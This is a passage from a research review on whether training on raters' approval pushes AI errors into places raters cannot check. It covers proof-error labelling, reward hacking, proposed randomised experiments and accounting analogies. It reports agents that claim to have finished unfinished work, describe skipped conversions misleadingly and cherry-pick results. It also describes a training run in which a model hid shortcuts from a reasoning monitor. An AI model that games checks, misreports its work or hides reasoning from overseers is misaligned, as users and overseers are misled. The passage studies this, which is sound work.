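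The descriptions of the individual proofs show a phrase like "fundamental result" attached to only four of these claims, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that all of them had one. In one of the four, the model states that two probability measures are equivalent, calls this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasons correctly from there to a false conclusion. The other four errors had no such label. In those proofs, the model applied a real theorem where its conditions don't hold, or carried over a manipulation that works only in a simpler setting.

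Eight proofs from one mid-range model are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a search for telltale words can miss half of the cases. Testing the search would also require counting the correct steps that contain these words, because mathematicians write "clearly" before many steps that are clear. If 10% of the steps with such words are wrong, and so are 10% of the steps without them, the words don't help find errors.

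### Labelling the first wrong step

Several projects have people mark the first wrong step in a model's solution. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines this as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Marking only the first wrong step avoids counting one mistake many times when later steps follow correctly from it. The marking is slow, though, and the labels in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work.

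The rule can also mislead anyone measuring skew. Suppose 100 proofs of one theorem all contain an explicit calculation at step 3 and a claim treated as obvious at step 8. Experts mark step 3 as the first error in 50 proofs and step 8 in 25. Both steps failed half the time, because only 50 proofs were still sound when they reached step 8, but the raw counts make the calculation look twice as error-prone. Researchers should divide the number of first errors at each kind of step by the number of proofs that were sound up to that point.

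Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, collected a much larger set, with expert labels on more than 40,000 solutions to problems from school to undergraduate level. They built it to train an automatic checker, and two of their choices make it unsuitable as it stands for measuring skew. First, another model condensed each solution before the experts saw it, cutting dead ends and repetition, which will have removed some of what made the original hard to follow. Second, they mostly chose solutions on which their current checker gave inconsistent verdicts. This is efficient for improving a checker, but it makes errors that are hard to locate more common in the sample than in the models' ordinary work.

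The First Proof reports may be a better source despite their small number. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns them into a list of distinct errors, each with the exact passage that contains it. It drops one of the four systems because that system's proofs contained too many errors, and it keeps only proofs on which the referees agreed. A skew test would still need labels for the correct steps in the same proofs and a measure of how often raters notice an error in each kind of step.

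### Rewards for answers and rewards for whole proofs

Two common ways of rewarding mathematical work miss different kinds of errors, so they should leave errors in different places. A reward for the final answer misses false steps that don't change it, such as two sign errors that cancel out. Wu and colleagues estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in a large dataset checked only by final answer contain flawed reasoning. This roughly measures how often such checks miss flaws, but not where in the solutions the flaws are.

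A judge that grades the whole proof can penalise cancelling errors, but it can miss other errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges were more lenient than human experts about unstated assumptions. On one problem about graphs, experts gave half marks to proofs that never stated that the graph had to be connected, and the model judges did not penalise the omission properly. Training on such a judge's verdicts should remove the errors it detects and leave the missing assumptions. The grading rules also affect which errors remain. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) instructs its model judge to fail any proof that calls a step trivial when the step isn't immediately obvious, so a proof that glossed over a step in this way would fail whenever the judge detected it.

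Testing these predictions requires three copies of one model: the baseline, a copy rewarded for final answers and a copy rewarded for whole proofs, as graded by a judge. All three would attempt the same problems, and experts who don't know which copy wrote a proof would label its steps up to the first error. If the rewards affect where errors occur, the answer-trained copy should keep more false steps that don't change the answer, and the judge-trained copy should keep more unstated assumptions. A third kind of reward, from software that checks every formal step, would allow few of either. The labelled proofs available so far come from mixtures of released models, whose training differs in too many ways for them to substitute for these copies.

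### One user's account of agents that oversell

An agent that works for hours usually ends with a report on what it did, and a busy user may read nothing else. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes many ways such reports mislead. His account is based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

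He found that the agents often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, or cheated without clearly saying so. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult and hard to check with a program. Within a task, the agents tended to skip the parts they were more likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily verify.

In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous operation, in which a program can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

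Greenblatt suspects that training caused much of this. If graders can't check some parts of a task, an agent may score higher by silently skipping a part that could visibly fail than by attempting it. This is the skew hypothesis applied to an agent's report, and it roughly predicts the pattern he describes.

He also has doubts about this explanation, because for many of his examples he can't tell how much of the failure came from misalignment and how much from lack of ability. An agent that relaxes a difficult constraint may not have understood why it mattered, and one that writes narrow tests may have poor judgement about testing. The agents' quick admissions suggest that they had the relevant information, but, as Shkolnikov's secret-number example showed, a model's answer to a later question is weak evidence about what it was computing earlier.

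This is one person's experience, supplemented by what others have told him, with no systematic count of tasks or failures. He points out that he uses agents in an unusual way, on hard problems and for long periods without supervision, which makes these failures more common and more visible. A selection effect could also produce the same impression even if agents behaved the same way on all work. On easily tested work, an agent can find and fix its mistakes before the user sees them, so the mistakes that reach the user will be mostly on work without good tests.

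Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the problems he describes will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. But he thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree. If developers fix the noticeable failures first, that alone will concentrate the remaining failures where raters cannot check, even as agents' reports become more honest overall.

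### Real numbers from the wrong run

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied the numbers in agents' reports more systematically. It used a benchmark on which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the benchmark's integrity check. The benchmark released the files from every run, so the researchers could trace a number in a paper to the experiment that produced it.

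Researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An automatic check that tests only whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

So most of the errors are ones that a quick check would miss. That alone doesn't show that training contributed, because an agent that copies numbers from its own files will make this kind of error whenever it copies from the wrong line. "Four in five" is also a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the agent makes them.

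The direction of the errors would be more informative. Errors from careless copying should make an agent's method look worse about as often as better, whereas a reward for impressive results would favour errors that make it look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a related case from another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed that they had selected it. Each submitted number can be real and correctly labelled, so tracing it to its run would not reveal the selection.

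The team's checking program uses the words around a number to decide which result the number should match. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable. But 57% of the claims it couldn't certify in one sample, and 72% in another, were also traceable. Counting uncertified numbers as errors would therefore greatly overstate the error rate, most of all in papers whose wording is hard for the program to match.

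### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Code allows a more direct comparison between a quick check and a careful one. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has compared whether agents' code passes automated tests with whether a project's maintainers would accept it. The test results correspond to the rater's judgment, and the maintainers' verdict is closer to a gold label.

A gap between the two verdicts doesn't by itself show a skew, because maintainers also reject working code for reasons that automated tests don't cover, such as style or missing documentation. To test for a skew, maintainers would have to identify which part of the code is wrong and separate faulty behaviour from matters of taste. Researchers could then compare error rates in tested and untested code. Greenblatt's asynchronous conversion would count as an error in untested code, since the tests never ran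 the new functions.

The missing comparison is harder to arrange for agents than for citations or proofs. A baseline model may be unable to complete a long task, and the tasks on which Greenblatt saw the most trouble have no easily obtained gold label to reward. Researchers could avoid the second problem by choosing tasks that a program can check thoroughly. They would train one copy of an agent on rewards from a reviewer who reads its report and runs a few visible tests. They would train the other on rewards from the full set of tests, hidden from the first copy and its reviewer, with a penalty for any false statement about what it had completed. Both copies would then do new tasks, and the hidden tests would show which parts each had left undone. If approval training taught the first copy to skip work its reviewer couldn't check, it should leave more of that work unfinished than the second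 copy does, and more often report it as done.

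## Changing raters' tools at random to see whether errors move

Studies of finished citations, proofs and agents' reports can't rule out that errors gather in some places because the work there is harder. An experimenter can rule this out by changing only what raters can check. For a random selection of the material, raters get a tool that exposes errors. The tool doesn't change how hard the model's work is, and random selection makes hard material as likely to get the tool as easy material.

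Difficulty can't make errors vary with the random assignment of tools. It can still change the size of the effect, since better checking may make little difference where the model nearly always fails.

### The design, step by step

Suppose experimenters are training a model that answers technical questions with code and citations.

1. They choose eight kinds of content that are easy to tell apart: Python functions, database queries, spreadsheet formulas, shell scripts, and citations to court rulings, patents, clinical trial records and company accounts. The baseline model must make some errors in each kind, or there will be nothing for training to move.
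2. They sort the code into two pairs and the citations into two pairs, matching kinds with similar baseline error rates. A coin toss decides which kind in each pair gets a tool. For code the tool is a code runner, and for citations it is a source finder that opens the cited document at the right page.
3. They train the baseline model on raters' approval, and the raters keep those tools for the whole run. The model never gets the tools, because they would make its own work easier.
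4. They train a mirror-image run from the same checkpoint, on the same prompts in the same order, in which the other kind in each pair gets the tool.
5. They train more runs in which raters have no tools at all, then repeat everything with new coin tosses and new random seeds.
6. They score new answers from every run against gold labels.

The mirror-image runs let the experimenters compare each kind of document across runs. Patents may be much harder to summarise than trial records, but they are equally hard in both runs. *RARE* (2026) applies the same idea to a change in scoring criteria. Two copies of a model start from the same state and see the same data in the same order, but only one switches to the revised criteria.

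The annotators who supply the gold labels must be able to open every source and run all the code, whichever tools the raters had, because the raters' own verdicts can be misleading. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) repeatedly retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of the errors that a judge model caught. The judge estimated in every round that about 3% of the answers users received were wrong, but the true figure rose as high as 32%.

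The raters' verdicts should also go directly into the reward. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model learns to predict the verdicts from the text alone. Because it can't open a cited patent, it would pass on little of what raters found with the source finder. Using judge models as raters, with the same tools, would make direct verdicts practical.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table compare each kind of content with the same kind in runs where raters had no tools.

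| Explanation | Errors in kinds with a tool | Errors in kinds without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | No change | No change |
| Random mistakes | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Selective removal | Fall | No change |
| Substitution of hidden errors for visible ones | Fall | Rise |

If difficulty alone explains the errors, the same kinds have the most errors in every run. If the errors are random, the worst kinds vary from run to run. Migration is a shift of errors from one kind of place to another after raters' tools change, and it shows up as a fall in one column and a rise in the other.

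The formula for ideal training shows how large the migration could be. Suppose the model can answer a question about a drug from a trial record or from a patent. Before training, it answers correctly 40% of the time and misreports a trial record or a patent 30% of the time each. Raters catch 10% of either kind of error without the finder and 90% with it. The value of 1/β is 4.

| | Correct | Trial record wrong | Patent wrong |
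|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Trained, no finder | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Trained, finder for trial records | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Trained, finder for both | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Giving raters the tool for finding trial records raises patent errors from 25% to 33%, even though they check patents exactly as before. The tool is still worth having because accuracy rises by 16 points.

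Comparing with the no-tool runs is also more sensitive than comparing with the baseline model. If 1/β is 8, patent errors end at 20% without the finder and 25% with it. Both are below the starting 30%, so comparing with the baseline would suggest that no errors had moved to patents.

Errors can move only where the model has a choice. If a prompt requires a patent and allows only one mistake, giving raters a tool that finds trial records doesn't change the patent error rate, which stays at 22% in the case where 1/β is 4. Some prompts should therefore let the model choose the source. The experimenters should also count how many citations of each kind the model gives, because it might make more patent errors by citing more patents, even if its error rate on patents stays the same.

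The types of error can also shift within one kind of output. A code runner exposes a crash but not a formula with the wrong units, so unit errors may become a larger share of the errors in code that raters can run. Annotators should record the type of each error as well as its location.

### Why a coin toss for each answer fails

Randomising individual answers would give thousands of units instead of eight, but the experiment would almost certainly show no effect. All the answers come from one set of weights, and the model can respond only to differences it can recognise. If raters get the finder for a random half of the patent questions, nothing in a question shows which half it belongs to, so the model learns from the average of the two detection rates.

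In the earlier example of selective removal, errors fell from 30% to about 1% where raters caught 90% of them and to about 22% where they caught 10%. Tossing a coin for each kind of content to decide whether raters get the finder would produce that contrast. If the coin is tossed for each answer instead, average detection is 50% and errors fall to 5.5% in both halves. Comparing the halves then shows no difference, even though the finder prevented most of the errors.

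Experiments on people, like the ones on tax notices in Ecuador and audits in Indonesia, can assign checks to individual firms or villages because each firm or village makes its own decisions. The nearest equivalent in a test of a model is a separately trained copy of it.

Repeating a small set of questions many times might let the model memorise which ones raters check closely. That would create a difference on those questions that would not carry over to new ones.

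*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came close to randomising individual criteria. A judge model scored answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and at each training step the researchers ignored a random 30% or 50% of each list. Over many draws, every criterion keeps the same fraction of its influence on the reward, apart from a scaling step that cancels out. No group of criteria stays checked or unchecked throughout a run, so the random draws don't create two groups to compare within it.

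The draws did change training as a whole. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, ignoring half the criteria raised the score a stronger judge gave from 50.4% to 57.4%, averaged over steps 400 to 600. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because a shortcut aimed at one criterion no longer reliably earned reward. They had only one run per condition, so some of the gain could be variation between runs.

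Experimenters can still toss a coin for each answer if they show the model the result. They could begin each prompt with a meaningless tag, "blue" or "green", chosen by the toss, and give raters the finder only for blue prompts. If the trained model then misreports more patents on green prompts than on blue ones, difficulty can't explain the gap, because the tags were random. Swapping the tags on new questions would test whether the errors follow the tag, without retraining.

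But a null result from this version would be hard to interpret, because the model might not learn what the tags mean. A plain statement such as "the reviewer can open your sources" would be easier to learn from, though a model might react to it even before this training. *why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability influence whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task. The tags also test a narrower ability, since a model could put its errors in patents whenever patents are hard to check without learning to read a tag.

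### Spillover from one kind to another

Checking one kind of content can change the errors in other kinds, an effect called spillover. Harmful spillover is called migration. Spillover can also be helpful, as when a model that learns to quote trial records accurately also quotes patents more accurately.

Either sort makes the simplest comparison misleading. In the drug example, the run with a finder for trial records ends with 1% trial errors and 33% patent errors. About 24 points of that 32-point gap come from the fall in trial errors and 8 from the rise in patent errors. If better habits had instead cut patent errors to 15%, the gap would have been only 14 points, and the finder would have looked less useful when it was more useful. Telling these cases apart requires runs without any tools.

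Rajput and colleagues measured helpful spillover in a simulation with a simple classifier. A checker approved everything in a region covering 70% of the inputs, so errors there never entered the training data. Over eight rounds, approved errors still fell from 33% to 25% of all outputs. In a control where the checker caught every error and training again used only the rejected items, the classifier's total error rate was 28.3%. With the flawed checker it was 30.4%, so the blind spot added only about two percentage points.

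Language models may not generalise as easily as the simulated classifier. When Rajput and colleagues trained real language models on the errors a judge caught, the models got worse. The simulation still shows that the blind spot can be large even when the difference between checked and unchecked kinds is small.

Choosing distinct kinds reduces spillover. Yang and colleagues found that near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of ignoring one of them. If three criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. In logged verdicts on science answers, the average correlation between an ignored criterion and its closest remaining match was 0.41, and ignoring correlated criteria as a group reduced it to 0.07.

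Similar content can have the same effect in the tools experiment. A patent and the court ruling that interprets it may contain the same claims, so a rater who opens the ruling has partly checked the patent. Experimenters should merge such kinds of document before tossing the coin. But fewer kinds means fewer possible coin results, so the experiment needs more training runs.

### How many training runs

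The number of runs needed depends on the claim. To test whether tools reduce errors in the kinds that have them, experimenters can compare kinds within each mirrored pair of runs, which cancels much of the variation between runs. With four pairs of kinds, the coins can fall in 16 ways, so if the tools had no effect, all four pairs would favour the kind with the tool one time in 16 (6.25%). One mirrored pair of runs therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold on this simple test. With two mirrored pairs and new tosses for the second, the chance that all eight comparisons favour the kind with the tool is one in 256.

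Testing for migration takes more runs, because experimenters have to compare errors of unchecked kinds with errors in separate runs where raters have no tools. If errors of unchecked kinds rise by twice the standard deviation between runs, about six runs of each type give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If they rise by one standard deviation, experimenters need about 17 runs of each type for the same chance.

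Runs can differ widely even with the same settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study that used a model as the judge, training on maths problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge approved. If each run has a 50% chance of collapsing, three runs will all turn out the same way a quarter of the time, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that collapse always happens or never does. Gupta and Joshi note that several of the field's central results each rest on a single run.

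The training runs need to be long enough as well as numerous enough. When another team built eight known biases into judge models, the models trained with those judges took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two. If training had stopped at 50 steps, all eight would have seemed harmless.

### Checking that the tool raised detection

If errors don't change after raters get a tool, the tool may have been useless or misleading, as online searches were in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. The experimenters therefore need to plant errors in every kind of content and have raters check it with and without the tool. They should also include copies without the planted errors, in case the tool makes raters reject more correct answers.

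A shift in raters' attention can also look like migration. A rater who has ten minutes for an answer and spends six opening trial records has less time for patents. Patent errors may then increase because raters check patents less carefully, not because better checking of trial records pushed errors there. Planting errors in the kinds of claim that raters have no tool to check would reveal the problem. Giving raters a fixed time for each part of an answer would prevent most of it.

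Testing the tool once before training isn't enough, because the model's errors change. Rajput and colleagues had the same judge review maths answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. A tool that works well on the baseline's errors may therefore work poorly on the trained model's. Raters should check samples of the model's wrong answers at the end of training, with and without the tool.

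We can also use these detection rates to predict how much each tool should reduce errors. By the formula for selective removal, with 1/β at 4, a tool that raises detection by 80 percentage points should lower the log odds of an error by 3.2, and one that raises it by 40 points should lower them by 1.6. Real training won't match these figures exactly, but errors should generally fall most in the kinds where a tool helped raters most. If errors fell just as much where the tool didn't help, something else about those runs probably caused the fall.

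### The nearest controlled evidence

Nobody appears to have run this full design. Rajput and colleagues report that the related work they reviewed does not track how the mix of a model's remaining errors changes as the model keeps training on a checker's verdicts. The closest experiments change a checker's blind spots while keeping the task the same.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers built different faults into a program that had the right answers. This table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

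| Checker used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

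The problems are equally hard in every row, so difficulty can't explain the differences. Accepting a random half of wrong answers did little harm, because nothing about a wrong answer showed whether it would pass. Faults tied to a recognisable feature did far more damage. Tossing a coin for each answer differs from tossing one for each kind of answer in the same way.

The "python" result also goes beyond selective removal. The Qwen model's error rate rose from about 79% before training to over 99% afterwards. It had learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. With "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to valid reasoning, so accuracy rose but stayed well below what a faultless checker achieved.

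The near-miss experiment comes closest to showing that errors follow a blind spot. By about step 50, the faulty checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all the remaining errors were within the range it accepted. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below. Again it came to accept nearly every wrong answer, so the remaining errors must have been concentrated on the accepted side. Training could have moved errors to that side, or it could have only removed errors from the other side. Distinguishing these explanations would require counts of near misses before and after training.

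Their other results help in choosing tools and kinds of content. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a faultless checker. A tool that catches half the errors in some kind of content may therefore be enough to change what the model learns. Another model never wrote "python" during training, so it never learned to exploit the fault. For this reason, the baseline model should already make errors in every kind of content chosen.

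Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with a faultless one at regular intervals. Doing this on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy in the milder cases, but the model usually still tended to trigger the fault. This is a reason to give raters their tools throughout a run, because a model trained with the tools only some of the time learns from a mixture of two conditions.

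The researchers repeated their main runs with three random seeds and found the same overall patterns. But they chose the faults themselves, and most are so crude that a careful human rater would catch them. They also tested only arithmetic and did not measure whether better checking of one kind of content moved errors to another.

Other research also finds that recognisable faults matter. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. In another, a judge model tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Random errors aren't always harmless, though, since one Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were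 reversed.

When a checker has a consistent fault that the model can't learn to trigger, such as a wrong entry in the answer key, accuracy usually falls gradually or stays about the same. That is another reason to choose kinds of content the model can recognise and produce at will.

This review can't replace a randomised experiment, because the 58 studies differ in their models, tasks and training lengths as well as their checkers. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most used maths problems, and the review leaves out most work on human preferences, so it is weak evidence about raters who read citations.

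### An accidental penalty at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used words associated with shortcuts. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

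If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought shortcuts were disappearing, even though they were becoming more common.

This resembles placement through harder-to-check writing, because the penalty made the shortcuts harder to see without making them rarer. But the run is weak evidence about raters' tools. Nobody assigned the penalty at random, and it changed what training punished rather than what raters could check. It also applied to all the reasoning, so there was no unpenalised content to compare. The model was learning other things during the same steps, which may have caused some of the increase in shortcuts.

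In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. But the quoted passage doesn't give that run's rate of shortcuts or the share that went unmentioned. Both were small research runs, not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe the training of Gemini 4 Argon.

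## Managers and taxpayers who misreport where auditors cannot check

Company managers and taxpayers also answer to reviewers who can check only part of their work. Managers prepare a company's accounts, and an outside auditor examines a sample of the entries. A taxpayer fills in a return, and the tax agency compares some of its lines with records from employers and banks. A false figure that the reviewer misses goes unpunished and often benefits the person who reported it. Researchers have studied where such figures turn up and, in a few cases, what happened to them after reviewers gained a new way to check.

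### Profits that depend on a forecast

Company accounts record income when the company earns it and costs when it incurs them, even if the cash moves later. These entries are called accruals. Suppose a furniture maker delivers $1 million of chairs to shops in December and gives them until March to pay. It books the full amount as revenue in December. Some shops will never pay, so the company must estimate that loss. If it expects to lose 4%, it records a bad-debt allowance of $40,000, which lowers December's profit by the same amount. An estimate of 2% would make the profit $20,000 higher.

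An auditor can check the sale by reading the delivery notes and writing to the shops, but nobody in December can check defaults that won't happen until March. If past losses ranged from 2% to 4%, the auditor has little reason to reject either figure, even if the manager privately expects 4% and books 2% to earn a bonus. The actual defaults in March won't prove that the manager misreported, because a reasonable estimate can turn out wrong.

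Managers sometimes overestimate losses on purpose, creating a reserve that they can release in a bad year to make profits look steady. Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, quotes a 1998 speech in which Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, complained that companies "stash accruals in cookie jars during the good times". A misleading allowance can therefore be too high or too low.

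Honest mistakes occur in the same entries. Yim describes how a US regulator fined the accounting firm Ernst & Young $2 million for failing to properly evaluate how much the drug company Medicis had set aside for returned products. Medicis corrected its accounts and said that it had been more profitable over the whole period than it first reported, and that independent reviews had found no improper effort to inflate earnings. These are the company's own claims, but we would not expect managers trying to impress investors to understate profit.

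### The unexplained part of a company's accruals

Outsiders can't observe why a manager chose an estimate, so researchers try to work out how much of a company's accruals is unusual. A company's total accruals are its earnings minus the cash its operations brought in. The standard method, the Jones model, predicts that total from the company's size, growth and equipment. Growth in sales usually leaves more unpaid bills, and more equipment means a larger yearly charge for wear. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, give the model as

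accruals / A = k1 · (1 / A) + k2 · (change in revenue / A) + k3 · (property and equipment / A) + residual

where A is the company's total assets a year earlier. They estimate k1, k2 and k3 separately for each industry in each year. Researchers treat the residual, which the model can't explain, as the "discretionary" part that managers chose.

Suppose a company with $100 million in assets earns $8 million and takes in $10 million of cash, so its accruals are −$2 million. If the model predicts −$4 million, the company's discretionary accruals are +$2 million, or 2% of assets. The manager may have trimmed the bad-debt allowance, or a large customer may have paid in January instead of December, which would also raise discretionary accruals. And if every company in the industry trims its allowances, the model treats that as normal.

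Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, tested several such measures on companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. The residual from the Jones model was worse at identifying these companies than unadjusted accruals. The researchers conclude that the usual adjustments for industry and performance add considerable error. Adjusting a language model's errors for difficulty could make the measure less accurate in the same way.

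### What auditors let through

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, avoided these estimates by surveying 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors recalled 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, that is, to steer its reported profit towards a figure it wanted.

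| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The auditor required an adjustment | 44% |
| The auditor decided that the client had followed the rules | 21% |
| The auditor lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong | 17% |
| Other reasons for no adjustment, usually that the amount was too small to matter | 18% |

In the 17% of cases without convincing evidence, the auditors suspected a problem but couldn't prove it. Raters of a language model can give a low mark on suspicion alone. Auditors also can't recall attempts they never noticed. If they noticed 60% of attempts, for instance, they corrected only about 26% of all attempts.

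The effect of a rule's precision depended on whether managers had structured the transaction around it. Managers were more likely to try to misreport, and auditors less likely to correct them, when the transaction was structured around a precise rule or when it was unstructured and the rule was vague.

The US lease rules of the time show how the first situation arises. Under one test, companies had to record a lease as a purchase, along with the debt, if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A manager who wanted to keep the debt off the books could arrange for 89%. The auditor could verify that figure and had no grounds to object, although the deal was effectively a purchase. Under a vague rule, such as one requiring a "reasonable" allowance, the manager doesn't need to arrange the transaction differently, because there is enough room to adjust the estimate.

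A precise check makes it easy to see whether a figure satisfies the rule, but not whether it gives a fair picture. Tests of computer programs have the same weakness.

Later research partly supports this. Segovia, Arnold and Sutton (2009) found in *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* that 114 experienced auditors were more willing to let clients manage earnings under detailed rules than under general principles. According to *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, precise rules led people preparing accounts to inflate income more when they had short-term incentives, but to report lower income when their incentives were long-term. *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* reports that earnings were more informative on average under general principles, but that managers still used the extra freedom when they were close to bankruptcy,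 about to issue shares or near an earnings target.

Auditors' own incentives may matter too. In the survey by Nelson and colleagues, auditors were more likely to require adjustments from small clients than from large ones. Clients pay their auditors, and losing a large client costs an auditor more. Raters don't depend on the model for income.

### Only the cases that regulators could prove

Enforcement records show which accounts companies misstated, but only for the companies that regulators pursued. Dechow and colleagues reviewed 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one financial report. Revenue was misstated most often, at about 55% of the companies, compared with about 25% for inventory and the cost of goods sold.

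This pattern may arise because the SEC has a limited budget and picks cases with strong evidence. So it may not count against the idea that misreporting gathers in hard-to-check estimates, even though revenue usually depends less on forecasts than a bad-debt allowance does. Suppose companies book 300 fake sales and 300 dishonest allowances, and regulators can prove 30% of the fake sales and 3% of the dishonest allowances. The records will then contain 90 fake sales and 9 dishonest allowances, so fake sales will look ten times as common when the two are equally common. Dechow and colleagues accept that many manipulators probably go unidentified.

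They also found that "soft" assets, meaning anything other than cash, property, plant and equipment, made up an unusually large share of misstating companies' assets. The value of soft assets depends more on assumptions, so managers have more room to adjust it. This is only weak evidence that managers misreport where auditors cannot check, because it describes whole companies and doesn't show that the misstatements were in the soft assets.

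The companies' accruals were already unusually high in the years before the alleged misstatements. Managers may have used up the freedom the accounting rules allowed before they broke the rules. Or they may have been too optimistic, built up stock that customers didn't buy, and then lied about the result. Dechow and colleagues say both explanations may be true.

### The dispute over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

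A new law that tightens checking can show whether misreporting moves in response. After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act created a board to oversee auditors, required top executives to certify their companies' accounts and increased the penalties for fraud.

The Act made it riskier to manipulate accruals, but managers can also reach a profit target by changing what the business does, for example by cutting the research budget or postponing repairs. Researchers call this real earnings management. Auditors find it hard to challenge because the accounts correctly record that the company spent less. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues quote, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would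 delay a new project even if it meant a small loss of value.

Cohen and colleagues (2008) examined 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. They found that accrual manipulation rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then fell, while real earnings management fell before the Act and then rose. Companies that had barely met an important target, such as the previous year's earnings or the analysts' forecast, showed the same change. They conclude that managers probably switched to methods that cost shareholders more but are harder to detect.

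The design can't establish that the Act caused the change. It compares earlier years with later ones, and a stock market crash and a recession also occurred around 2002. A company may cut its advertising in a recession because it is short of money.

Cohen and colleagues' measure of accrual manipulation has a related problem. They acknowledge that its errors probably vary with company performance, but argue that this would only make their model explain less of the variation. That is true only if the errors are unrelated to the periods the study compares. If performance changed around 2002, the errors could have changed with it and created part of the trend.

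Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) reran the analysis with other samples, models and definitions and added later years in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*. Their results support many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended on some of the design choices, and the trade-off between the two methods was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* covers 1996 to 2018 and contradicts the original study's central claim. It finds that real earnings management fell after the reforms and stayed lower, while accrual manipulation fell at first and later returned to its old level.

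These studies disagree about whether real earnings management rose or fell, and all must estimate what a company would normally have done. The Act is therefore weak evidence that managers switch to another form of misreporting when one becomes riskier. Tax records suit this question better because a tax agency can sometimes compare a taxpayer's figure with someone else's record of the same transaction.

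### Income that somebody else also reports

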